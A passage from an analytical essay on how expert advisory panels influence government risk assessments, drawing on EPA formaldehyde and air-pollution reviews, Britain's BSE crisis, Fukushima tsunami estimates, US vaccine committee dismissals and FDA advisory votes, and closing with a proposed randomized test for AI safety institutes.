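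Critics at the University of California, San Francisco, suspect that the real influence came from industry. According to UCSF PRHE's *EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025), the proposal closely follows arguments that the American Chemistry Council made in May 2024. The American Chemistry Council (2024) did argue that the standard IRIS approach was inappropriate for formaldehyde, but it sent those comments to the panel's docket six days before the panel met. The panel may have persuaded EPA with arguments it had heard from industry, or the panel, EPA and industry may all have relied on the same research. Health Canada and the World Health Organization had supported similar reasoning about irritation and cancer years earlier.

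The panels' advice therefore explains the proposal's contents better than EPA's reasons for making it, which is close to what Boswell calls substantiating. The conditions for substantiating are also present, since the law forbids EPA to consider costs when it evaluates a risk, so anyone who wants a different result has to make a scientific case for it. However, if EPA had wanted only the most lenient result, it could have kept the starting concentration at 0.5 ppm and cut the safety factor to 1. Instead, it lowered the concentration because some sensitive volunteers had reported irritation at 0.3 ppm with brief peaks of 0.6 ppm.

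The proposal may not be adopted in this form. Public comments closed on 2 February 2026, according to the National Law Review, and in September EPA still described the memorandum as a draft.

### How procedure can change a model later

People who think panels change models can reasonably reply that a procedural rule about which studies count also determines which numbers analysts can use. In an invented example, three studies of a chemical suggest safe levels of 2, 7 and 30 µg/m³, and the agency always adopts the lowest. A panel persuades it to exclude studies in which people reported their own symptoms by questionnaire. If the study that suggested 2 is one of these, the safe level rises to 7, even if the panel never discussed either number.

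An AI safety institute makes a similar choice when it decides whether tests of a model without its safeguards count as evidence of what criminals could do with the model. If it excludes those tests, its estimate of the danger will probably fall.

The best support for this reply in the formaldehyde record is EPA's treatment of Hodgkin lymphoma. In 2010 EPA calculated a unit risk for it even though the evidence that formaldehyde caused it was doubtful. The 2011 committee asked for clear criteria for judging causes. In 2022 EPA graded the evidence for each cancer and gave the evidence for Hodgkin lymphoma a poor grade, and in 2024 it did not include Hodgkin lymphoma among the cancers it attributed to formaldehyde. The change in procedure plausibly led to a change in structure, though it took more than ten years and new studies may have contributed.

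The reference concentration is a less encouraging example. For the 2022 draft, EPA used a 1984 survey of people living in mobile homes. In 2023 the National Academies' committee could not exactly repeat EPA's evaluation of this study, and it also found inconsistencies. The new procedures may have helped the committee find these problems, because outsiders can't repeat a method that nobody has written down. But the procedures had not prevented the problems, and EPA kept the draft's thresholds anyway.

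The December 2025 proposal supports the reply even less. In January, when EPA relied on the unit risk, and in December, when it proposed to abandon it, the law required the agency to use the "best available science" and to weigh the evidence. That requirement is so general that it leaves most of the choice to the people who apply it. In 2011 the National Research Council had asked for something much more specific. It wanted EPA to calculate the cancer risk with cell damage and repair included, and to present the results beside those based on direct damage to DNA. If EPA had been required to publish both calculations, its new leaders could still have preferred the threshold, but they would have had to show the other estimate next to it.

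## The view that governments decide how much a panel counts

The third view is that a panel's influence depends mainly on the government, which appoints the members, chooses the questions, and then acts on the advice, ignores it or dismisses the people who gave it. The EPA's handling of formaldehyde is consistent with this view. The agency's chemicals panel reported on formaldehyde once, in August 2024. One administration then kept the cancer estimate that the panel had criticised, and the next proposed to drop it.

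A government can change a panel's advice through appointments alone. Suppose five experts estimate the chance of some accident at 2%, 4%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and their panel recommends the middle figure, 10%. A minister then replaces the two members with the highest estimates with experts who think the chance is 3% and 5%. The recommendation falls to 4%, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. All the members may be competent.

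If the third view is right, official judgements of a risk should change when a government changes how it treats its advisers, even if the evidence stays the same. A panel that forced an unwelcome estimate on a government would count against the view.

### Southwood's report on mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") in 1986. The disease destroys the brains of cattle, which caught it from feed containing the remains of other animals. In spring 1988 the government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to advise on BSE and whether it could harm people. None of them specialised in diseases of this type.

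The working party had little direct evidence, because any human cases would probably take years to appear. It relied on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that people had lived with for more than two centuries and had apparently never caught. The working party thought BSE was probably scrapie that had reached cattle through their feed, and it expected the disease to be equally harmless to people.

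This argument holds only if BSE came from scrapie, scrapie does not infect people, and the disease did not become more dangerous to people when it passed through cattle. The working party had good evidence only that scrapie does not infect people.

It also assumed that cattle would be a "dead-end host", meaning they would not pass the disease on. A ban on the suspect feed, in force since July 1988, should then have ended the epidemic after about 17,000 to 20,000 cases, but Britain eventually confirmed more than 180,000.

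Southwood's group reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but added that if this judgement was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". The report thus included the three parts of a risk assessment that Kaplan and Garrick describe, namely a scenario, a likelihood and a consequence. Over the next seven years, ministers mostly repeated the judgement about likelihood without the warning about consequences.

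### How ministers used the report

The government began slaughtering cattle sick with BSE in August 1988, on the working party's early advice. In November 1989 it banned brain, spinal cord and some other offal from human food, although the working party had recommended keeping offal out of baby food only. Southwood told *New Scientist* in 1996 that his group had wanted cattle brain out of all human food but had thought the agriculture ministry would never accept it. If so, the prospect of refusal weakened the advice before the government received it.

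In May 1990, vets found a similar disease in a domestic cat. No cat was known to have caught scrapie, so the comparison with scrapie now looked doubtful. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded to the public alarm by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

In October 2000, a public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials sincerely believed that the risk was remote. Their mistake was to run a campaign of reassurance. They had treated a provisional opinion from 1989 as settled science and played down the offal ban's importance to public health. Phillips also criticised the working party for not doing enough about infected cattle that still looked healthy, and concluded that BSE had probably not come from scrapie.

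Given these findings, the case fits the third view less well than it first appears to. Ministers chose which half of the conclusion to repeat, but the scrapie comparison was the panel's own, and ministers believed it. A panel can thus make an error harder to correct. After February 1989, an official who doubted the comparison was no longer just questioning a hypothesis, but would have had to contradict four eminent scientists and every minister who had quoted them. Phillips recommended that departments keep enough expertise of their own to understand and question what advisory committees tell them.

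### The reversal of March 1996

The government had set up the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee as a standing panel in 1990. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons what the committee had agreed that day. The committee had considered ten cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease, in people under 42 (Hansard, 1996). It had found no adequate explanation in their medical histories, genetic tests or other possible causes. It still had no proof that people could catch BSE from beef, but it now thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban.

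The committee had accepted a pathway from cattle to people that the government had long treated as remote. Yet it also concluded that the risk from eating beef was now "likely to be extremely small", provided that the government took further measures. The new pathway added little to this estimate because the committee assumed that the controls had mostly blocked it. The estimate therefore depended on how well slaughterhouses followed the rules, and in 1995 inspectors had found some leaving spinal cord on carcasses.

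Dorrell promised to accept all the recommendations, saying it would be "a great mistake" for him or any other non-scientist to second-guess the advice. Harriet Harman, speaking for the opposition, asked for the most radical option the committee had considered. Dorrell replied that the committee had been free to recommend whatever it chose, but he did not name any option it had ruled out, so MPs could not tell whether it had rejected tougher measures on scientific grounds or because it thought them impractical. He promised, however, to have the evidence published in scientific journals.

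This is the best evidence against the third view in the BSE case. Ministers had defended beef for years by saying that they followed the experts, so they could hardly stop when the experts had bad news. But they would probably have had to make the announcement anyway, because the doctors who had found the ten cases published them in *The Lancet* a few weeks later.

Public alarm soon led the government to go further than its advisers had. The committee had recommended that meat from cattle over 30 months old be taken off the bone in licensed plants. Within weeks, after shops and farmers pressed for stronger action, the government banned almost all such meat from sale. The new form of CJD has since killed 178 people in Britain.

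### The earthquake assessment and Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) based its tsunami defences at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in February 2002. The method covered only places where earthquakes had caused tsunamis in the past, according to *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*. The calculation left out the sea near the Japan Trench off Fukushima because there was no such record there. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) describes how the company raised pumps and made buildings watertight to cope with a sea level of 5.4 to 5.7 metres.

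Five months later, the experts at the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion disagreed with this approach. They thought a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench between the Sanriku coast in the north and the Boso Peninsula near Tokyo, including off Fukushima. This would have changed the structure of the plant's safety case by adding a source of tsunamis that TEPCO's model did not contain.

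Their arithmetic was simple. They counted three such earthquakes along this part of the trench in about 400 years, or one every 133 years. If earthquakes occur at random with an average interval of $T$ years, the chance of at least one within $t$ years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

With $T = 133$ and $t = 30$, this comes to about 20%. The whole stretch was roughly four times as long as the section of fault that ruptures in a single earthquake, so any particular quarter of it would have an earthquake about every 530 years, which gives a chance of about 6% in 30 years.

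The experts acknowledged that they had little data and later rated their confidence in their estimates of the earthquake's location and frequency as low. In August 2002, the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake would do at Fukushima. According to emails that emerged in later lawsuits, TEPCO's staff resisted and the regulator dropped the matter.

TEPCO points out that the civil engineers did take up the headquarters' assessment, in a new probabilistic method they began studying in 2003. Analysts using such a method give a weight to each side of a dispute over whether a tsunami source exists, so they don't have to settle it. If they had thought it 50% likely that an earthquake off Fukushima could cause a tsunami, they would have entered one such earthquake every 1,060 years on average.

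This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, and it would have added the missing pathway to the model. A rate of one in 1,060 years is also very high for a nuclear plant. The American analysts of 1990 expected core-damage accidents once in tens of thousands of years, or less often. An earthquake doesn't necessarily cause a meltdown, but even people only half convinced by the headquarters had good reason to find out how high the water would rise. However, the existing safety case remained in use while the method was under study.

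TEPCO finally did the calculation in 2008. Its engineers took a model of the earthquake that devastated the Sanriku coast in 1896 and moved it south. This gave tsunami heights of 8.4 to 15.7 metres, with the highest at the southern end of the site (Japan Press Weekly, 2011). The ground around the first four reactors was only 10 metres above sea level.

TEPCO's managers did not start building defences. They said they needed to check the calculation and asked the civil engineers to study the question further. In 2009 a geologist on one of the regulator's own panels, Yukinobu Okamura, objected that TEPCO's review of the plant had ignored another huge tsunami, which struck the same coast in 869. The regulator approved TEPCO's interim report anyway and put off considering the tsunami.

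TEPCO showed the regulator its estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami on 7 March 2011. The head of the regulator's earthquake-safety section said afterwards that he had never seen the estimates before and had told TEPCO to respond quickly if they were right. TEPCO planned to produce a new assessment by October. Four days after the meeting, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

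The safety case stayed the same for nine years because neither TEPCO nor the regulator had to use the headquarters' assessment, and both had another group of experts whose method gave a more convenient answer. This supports the third view, except that the Japanese government did not act as one body. One part of it published the warning, the Cabinet Office's disaster council left large earthquakes off Fukushima out of its own planning, and the regulator deferred to TEPCO.

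It is also uncertain how much the assessment would have helped. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations records that the headquarters had considered an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, but the 2011 earthquake was magnitude 9.0. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. Three of the four judges thought that a sea wall based on the 2002 assessment would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. The fourth dissented. Watertight doors and generators on higher ground might have protected the plant even without an adequate wall.

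The Japan Society of Civil Engineers has since acknowledged that its members failed to anticipate an earthquake and tsunami of this size. The society's 2002 method, like Southwood's comparison with scrapie, was an expert judgement that became harder to question once an official assessment depended on it.

### The dismissed air pollution panel

American law requires EPA to consult the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee when it reviews its limits on common air pollutants. For each pollutant, EPA has usually added a larger panel of specialists. The panel on fine particles had about 20 members. In October 2018, an EPA staff member told them by email that their service had "concluded" and that the seven-member committee would review the science, according to E&E News' *EPA scraps science panel*.

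EPA also changed the committee. On 10 October 2018 the acting administrator, Andrew Wheeler, appointed five new members. By the end of the year, EPA had replaced all seven members, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, and some of the new members had long opposed regulation.

The dismissed scientists kept working, and in December 2018 they sent the committee 8 findings and 44 recommendations (CASAC PM Review Panel, 2018). They later argued that no group of seven could have the range of expertise the review needed (CASAC PM Review Panel, 2019). The committee partly agreed, and in April 2019 it asked EPA to bring the panel back or appoint a similar one. EPA instead gave it a pool of consultants, who could answer written questions.

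A year after their dismissal, 20 of the scientists met without EPA. The engineer H. Christopher Frey, who had led the seven-member committee from 2012 to 2015, chaired the group. The Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group that hosted them, announced their conclusions in *Air Pollution Experts Say Current Standards Must Be Strengthened* (2019). The scientists found that the existing limits did not adequately protect public health, and they wanted EPA to cut the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10.

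| Advisers | Advice on the annual limit | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed panel, October 2019 | 8 to 10 µg/m³ | No official standing |
| Seven-member committee, December 2019 | Divided between keeping 12 and lowering it | Kept 12, December 2020 |
| New committee with a new panel, March 2022 | Most members 8 to 10, the others 10 to 11 | Lowered it to 9, February 2024 |

EPA's scientists concluded in a 2019 draft assessment, released while the panel was disbanded, that the evidence could reasonably call the limit of 12 into question. The dismissal therefore had not made them less worried about particles, but it did affect the advice Wheeler received. With a divided committee, he could keep the existing limit and cite some of his official advisers in support. Keeping it would have been much harder if all of them had told him to lower it.

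After the 2020 election, the new administration also dismissed the committee's members and appointed others. The limit then fell to 9. New studies had appeared, but the dismissed panel had already recommended the same range in 2019, so the change of government probably mattered more than the new evidence.

In January 2025 the next administration again dismissed the committee's members, along with those of EPA's general Science Advisory Board. That November EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the limit of 9. Because it argued mainly that its previous leaders had not followed proper procedure, it could ask for the higher limit without first producing a new estimate of how many people the particles kill.

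### The vaccine committee

Removing the American vaccine advisers had faster effects. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and appointed replacements, several of them known for their doubts about vaccines.

Shortly before, Kennedy had changed the advice on Covid-19 vaccines for children and pregnant women without the committee. According to Medical Economics (2026), the new members then voted in 2025 to remove the preservative thimerosal from flu vaccines, weaken the recommendation for Covid-19 vaccines and limit the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns.

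The hepatitis B vote shows how a recommendation can depend on which pathways a panel takes seriously. Doctors had given the vaccine to nearly all newborns, but the new committee left the decision to parents and doctors if the mother had tested negative for the virus. Testing the mother protects the baby well if she is the only likely source and the result is right. It doesn't protect against a false negative, an infection she catches after the test, or a relative who carries the virus without knowing it. Earlier committees had recommended a dose at birth for everyone because it covers all of these. The new members accepted that the other routes existed but gave them much less weight.

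In January 2026 the health department cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11, according to CIDRAP's *Federal judge blocks Kennedy's changes to childhood vaccine policy*. It did this without a vote or advice from the committee, even though Kennedy had chosen the members himself.

Susan Monarez led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which receives the committee's recommendations. She told senators in September 2025 that Kennedy had fired her after she refused to promise in advance to approve whatever the new committee recommended. Kennedy denied this.

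The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over four of the government's actions, including the January cuts, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy put the cuts on hold, suspended the appointments of Kennedy's members and stayed all their votes from 2025. He wrote that bypassing the committee indicated "an abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise embodied by that committee", according to Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*. He also found that Kennedy had replaced the old members without the rigorous screening the government used to do.

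The order is preliminary, and the government has appealed. In June 2026 its lawyers complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Their complaint is fair at least about the committee, because Murphy suspended the new members without bringing back the old ones. For the time being, the country kept its earlier recommendations but had almost no one to revise them.

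### Boards on AI and cybersecurity

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including those on the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The department had created the board in April 2024 to advise on AI in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. Its 22 original members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The board had helped the department write a framework setting out what AI developers, infrastructure operators and governments should each do to keep such systems safe.

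The framework did not estimate how likely an AI failure was, so risk judgements from before and after the dismissal cannot be compared. The department lost more when it dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that investigated major hacks. The board was examining how Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies. An investigation of that kind could have found a route into the networks that nobody had modelled.

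The British government closed two AI boards in 2023 with much less publicity. One was the AI Council, whose outside experts from business, universities and other organisations had advised ministers since 2019. The other was the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Record reported that this board had closed in September, the same month the Frontier AI Taskforce announced the board that now advises the AI Security Institute. The government said it would draw on a broader range of experts, including some former members, without a formal board.

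Consulting individual specialists as the need arises can be a reasonable way for a government to get advice. AI changes quickly, and a minister who needs to know about a new hacking technique may learn more by phoning the right specialist than by asking a board appointed three years earlier. But specialists consulted this way can answer only the questions the government asks, while a standing board can at least put an unwelcome subject on its own agenda and record that the minister did not reply.

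Neither British board is known to have changed an estimate of AI risk, and the government's published views on AI did not visibly change when the boards closed. The closures show that a government can end a panel easily, but they are no evidence that doing so removed anything from its risk models.

### How far law, publication and rival panels help

Defenders of advisory panels can reply that governments are less free than these cases suggest, because some panels have a basis in law. EPA could abolish the particle panel by email because no statute required it, but statutes do require EPA's seven-member committee and the nuclear regulator's committee on reactor safeguards, so neither agency could abolish its committee. Frey told NC State, his university, that federal courts have generally required EPA to follow the seven-member committee's scientific advice unless it has a compelling reason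 not to.

That makes the committee powerful but also makes control of its membership more valuable. Congress protected the seven seats, but three administrations in a row have removed or replaced the people in them. The law also gives the members some protection. In 2017 EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its committees, which excluded many leading academics but not scientists employed by industry. Courts ruled against the policy in 2020 and EPA dropped it, but the particle committee had already given its advice by then.

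Murphy's order came sooner, nine months after Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee, and it put the new recommendations on hold. But the order rests on how the government made its decisions, not on how many vaccines children need. Even if a higher court agrees with Murphy, Kennedy could still appoint similar members after better screening and ask them to vote for the same changes. He would have to give reasons in public, which might be difficult for some of the changes.

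Publication would have made more difference in Japan than it did in Britain. Anyone could read Southwood's warning about serious consequences in February 1989, but ministers went on reassuring people for seven years. In Japan, the headquarters' assessment was also public, but TEPCO kept the figure of 15.7 metres to itself for almost three years. A town council that knew the figure would not have needed to understand seismology to ask why the plant was prepared for less than half that height.

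Rival panels can keep an estimate in circulation after a government has rejected it, as Frey's group did with its range of 8 to 10. When the administration changed, EPA hired Frey as a senior science official and later set the limit in the middle of that range. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own vaccine schedule, and in September 2025 several western states formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, so a parent in California could get advice from experts whom Kennedy could not dismiss.

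A rival panel would find AI risk much harder to assess if the evidence were secret. Frey's scientists could work from published studies of air pollution and EPA's own drafts, and paediatricians have decades of data on vaccines. But experts dismissed from an AI safety institute would lose access to its tests of unreleased models and might be forbidden to discuss what they had already seen.

Having several panels can also make advice easier to ignore. When the Japanese regulator disregarded the headquarters' warning, it could rely on the civil engineers' method instead. TEPCO was still waiting for further advice from the engineers when the tsunami came.

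## How influence can be told apart from agreement

The three views differ first on what it means when a panel and a government body reach the same conclusion. Suppose an AI safety institute and its panel both think that a new AI model doubles an attacker's chance of success. The panel may have persuaded the institute, the institute may already have reached that conclusion from the same evidence, or the government may have appointed panel members who were likely to agree.

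The best-measured expert panels advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices. The FDA had 34 standing committees of outside experts in 2023 (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023, *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*). The committees usually vote in public, often on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the FDA is free to ignore their votes. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of votes with the decisions that followed.

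These votes concern decisions, not risk models. If a committee votes against a drug and the FDA rejects it, the agency's view of the drug's side effects may not have changed. If the committee persuades the FDA that a side effect is twice as common as it thought, but the agency still considers the drug worth approving, the risk model changes without affecting the decision. The FDA's record can help show how to measure a panel's influence, but not how often panels change risk models.

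### What the FDA did after the votes

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on drugs or devices. It compares one vote from each meeting with the FDA's final action. The two disagreed 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases the FDA was stricter than its committee.

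Safety measures for products already on sale were an exception. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA departed from the advice in 13 of 27 such cases, and in 12 of them failed to take a safety measure within a year.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. But when the FDA and its committee disagreed about a new drug, the FDA was usually more lenient, which seems to contradict the earlier study.

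Most of the contradiction disappears if both studies use the same deadline. The table gives Daval and colleagues' results for new drugs at two dates. (The later column leaves out eight votes that the committees replaced with new ones.)

| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 | 142 |
| Committee in favour, FDA did not approve | 22 | 5 |
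| Committee against, FDA approved | 8 | 20 |
| Committee against, FDA did not approve | 58 | 40 |
| Agreement | 86% | 88% |

After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its committee in 22 cases and more lenient in 8. By November 2022, it had been stricter in 5 and more lenient in 20. Many of the later approvals came years after the vote, when companies may have had new evidence. For drugs that the FDA eventually approved, approval came a median of 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

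*FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) reports that Genevieve Kanter of the University of Southern California thinks the imbalance between how often the FDA followed positive and negative votes shows that it was looking for reasons to approve drugs. But after one year the imbalance was small, with the FDA having followed 85% of the positive votes and 88% of the negative ones. Her interpretation therefore depends on the later approvals, and the committees might have come to support some of those drugs too. The FDA asked committees to vote again on six drugs they had opposed. The committees supported all six in the second vote, and the FDA then approved them.

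### Agreement by chance

A high rate of agreement is less impressive when both sides usually say yes. Suppose a committee and an agency each approve 75% of products, and each decides by drawing lots without looking at the evidence or at the other's answer. They both approve 0.75 × 0.75 of the products and both reject 0.25 × 0.25, so they agree this often:

$$A_0 = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625$$

If the actual rate of agreement is $A$, the share of the possible improvement over chance is

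$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 if the two sides agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. With the 78% agreement that Zhang and colleagues found and the 62.5% expected by chance, kappa is (0.78 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.41.

The 75% approval rates are invented, but Daval and colleagues published enough detail to calculate kappa with real rates. By November 2022, the committees had supported 71% of the new drugs and the FDA had approved 78%, which would produce 62% agreement by chance. Actual agreement was 88%, so kappa was about 0.68, and it was about 0.69 one year after the votes. The gap between 0.41 and 0.68 doesn't show that the committees became more influential, because the 0.41 rests on an assumption and the studies covered different products and years.

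### Why the rest is not all influence

A committee and an agency can agree far more often than chance because both are usually right. Suppose that 75% of drugs deserve approval, and that the committee and the agency each judge 90% of drugs correctly, never communicate, and make independent errors. They will both be right about 81% of the drugs and both wrong about 1%, so they agree on 82%. Kappa is about 0.57, higher than the 0.41 above, even though the committee has no influence on the agency.

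*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) explains that researchers may read a statistical link as cause and effect if no unmeasured factor distorts it and they know which event came first. It describes how researchers defended the link between smoking and lung cancer. A hidden cause, such as a gene, could have explained the link away only if it was associated with a ninefold increase in smoking, and every candidate fell well short. This defence doesn't work for the FDA's committees, because the committees and the agency both study the clinical trial results to reach a decision, which makes those results an obvious and very strong common cause.

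The committee votes before the FDA decides, but FDA staff answer the members' questions before the vote, so the agency may have persuaded the committee rather than the reverse. Daval and colleagues mention three explanations for the high agreement, and the counts fit all three: the advisers may convince the FDA, they may correctly predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants.

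An agency might also follow advice that it doesn't believe. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although no member of its advisory committee had voted for it. Daval and Kesselheim describe the outcry among medical, legal and public health experts as unprecedented in the FDA's history. Officials who want to avoid another outcry may follow the next committee's advice even if it doesn't persuade them. The committee would then have influenced their decision but not their estimate of the risk.

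Disagreement can also hide influence. If a committee opposes a drug because it harms people with weak hearts, and the FDA approves it for everyone else, a yes-or-no comparison counts the vote as ignored. Daval and colleagues could not systematically compare the uses that committees had discussed with those the FDA approved. According to a federal database cited in *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024), the FDA fully follows 84% of its committees' recommendations and partly follows another 10%. A yes-or-no comparison has to count that 10% as either followed or ignored.

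The votes also leave out much of the advice. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that her study would miss members' hesitation about their votes. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said in 2023 that committees were there to give advice, not "gladiator votes", according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter that defends voting. His point is a good reason not to judge a committee's influence by votes alone, but outsiders would find it even harder to judge without them.

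### Attempts to isolate the effect

*Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (Lavertu and Weimer, 2011) compares FDA decisions with the size of the committee's majority as well as the result of its vote. In data from 1997 to 2006, the FDA was more likely to approve a drug when a larger share of the committee supported it. It also approved drugs and devices sooner after votes with larger majorities. The committee's influence could explain these patterns, but so could the strength of the evidence, because a drug with excellent trial results would get a large majority and a quick approval even if the FDA ignored the vote.

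Lavertu and Weimer also examined why the FDA consults committees, which matters because the FDA may consult them on unusual cases. That part of their analysis covers only approved products because they lacked the necessary data on products the FDA turned down.

Close votes would allow a sharper comparison. The evidence for a drug that wins 7 to 6 is probably about as good as the evidence for one that loses 6 to 7. If the FDA approved narrow winners much more often than narrow losers, the vote itself would be the likely reason. Researchers would need many close votes, though, and they would measure only the effect of winning a majority. They would miss what the FDA learned from the panel's discussion, which would be much the same in both cases.

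*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the recommendations of permanent and temporary members at 88 drug committee meetings. Temporary members join for a particular meeting because of their expertise. In 12 meetings, only the temporary members as a group recommended what the FDA went on to do, and in 6, only the permanent members did. The temporary members may have known more about the disease, or the FDA may have picked people who shared its views. A split at least this uneven would also happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

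A change in the voting rules of FDA advisory committees comes closer to an experiment. Until 2007, members voted one after another and explained their votes in turn. Since then they have voted at the same time. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and finds that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the change. Most of the fall came from broader discussions before the vote. The drugs that committees recommended after the change were also less likely to leave the market for safety or efficacy reasons or to receive the FDA's most serious kind of warning.

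The new rule changed how committees voted without changing the drugs, so researchers could use it to test whether the FDA's decisions changed with the votes. They would still have to rule out the effects of other changes in drug regulation around 2007. The published results mostly concern the quality of the advice rather than what the FDA did with it. Canen and Iaryczower's work also concerns quality. They built a mathematical model of how members learn during a meeting, and estimated that seven of fifteen committees would make the correct recommendation more than 80% of the time. Accuracy is a good reason to give a committee influence, but an accurate committee would agree with an accurate agency even if it had no influence.

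### Whom the agency consults, and when

The FDA chooses which drugs go to a committee and what to ask, and it doesn't routinely explain either choice. These choices alone can change how often the FDA and its committees agree. Suppose FDA staff expect a committee to agree with them on 80 of 100 drugs and disagree on the other 20. If the committee actually agrees on 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, the overall rate is 78%. If the FDA stops consulting committees about the second group, the rate rises to 90%, even though no committee has become more persuasive.

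The FDA has become much more selective about convening its advisory committees. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of its drug committees in 2012 and only 18 in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings in 2025. The FDA went against the committee after three of them, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. This may reflect a change of attitude under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., but with only seven votes, three or more disagreements would happen about 9% of the time even if the underlying rate were still 16%.

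In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said he didn't think committee meetings on individual drugs were needed. He later seemed to retreat from this, and resigned in November. The next drug committee meeting was on 30 April 2026, nine months after the previous one. The committee voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug and 7–1 for a new use of another, according to McKenzie in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*.

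The FDA has also tried other kinds of panel, including two "expert panels" in summer 2025, on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone treatment for the menopause. Worst Pills, Best Pills objects that FDA leaders handpicked the members. If they did, the FDA's later agreement with the panels would be very weak evidence that they influenced it.

In July 2026 another panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids), despite little evidence that they were safe or useful. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called the vote a victory for Kennedy's agenda. The week before, FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In September the agency began a nationwide search for new committee members, promising a wider range of "qualified voices" (FDA, 2026), so the committees of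 2027 may differ from those that researchers have studied.

### A test for an AI safety institute

An AI safety institute could avoid many of these problems because it can keep copies of its risk models and decide by lot which ones a panel sees. It should settle the design before it starts. *A Causal Roadmap for Generating High-Quality Real-World Evidence* (2023), written for medical research, recommends specifying the whole study in advance, including the analysis, or else concluding that the study isn't feasible yet and identifying the missing data. For an institute, the test could work like this:

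1. Staff finish an assessment and save a dated copy of the risk model, with all its pathways, numbers, ranges and thresholds.
2. Only then does someone outside the team draw lots to decide whether the panel sees the assessment now or three months later.
3. If the panel sees it now, staff log every comment, what they did about it and why.
4. Staff in both groups get the same time to revise the assessment and then save a second copy.
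5. Two people who don't know which group the assessment belongs to compare the copies and classify each change as structural, parameter or procedural.

The second group, similar models that the reviewers never see, is essential because staff revise their models even without outside comments. The drafts of the American reactor model of 1990 can't be compared this way because no such group existed. The log can link a change to a comment, but it can't show whether staff would have made the same change a month later without the comment.

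Suppose an institute runs the test on 40 assessments, with the invented results below. Each number is how many assessments had at least one change of that kind.

| Kind of change | Panel consulted (20) | Panel not yet consulted (20) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 9 | 4 | 25 percentage points |
| Parameter | 15 | 14 | 5 percentage points |
| Procedural | 18 | 8 | 50 percentage points |

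The comparison suggests that the panel was responsible for structural changes in about five assessments, rather than the nine that the first group alone would indicate. The panel hardly affected how often staff changed a number. Its largest effect was on procedure, as the second view predicts, but the extra structural changes would support the first view.

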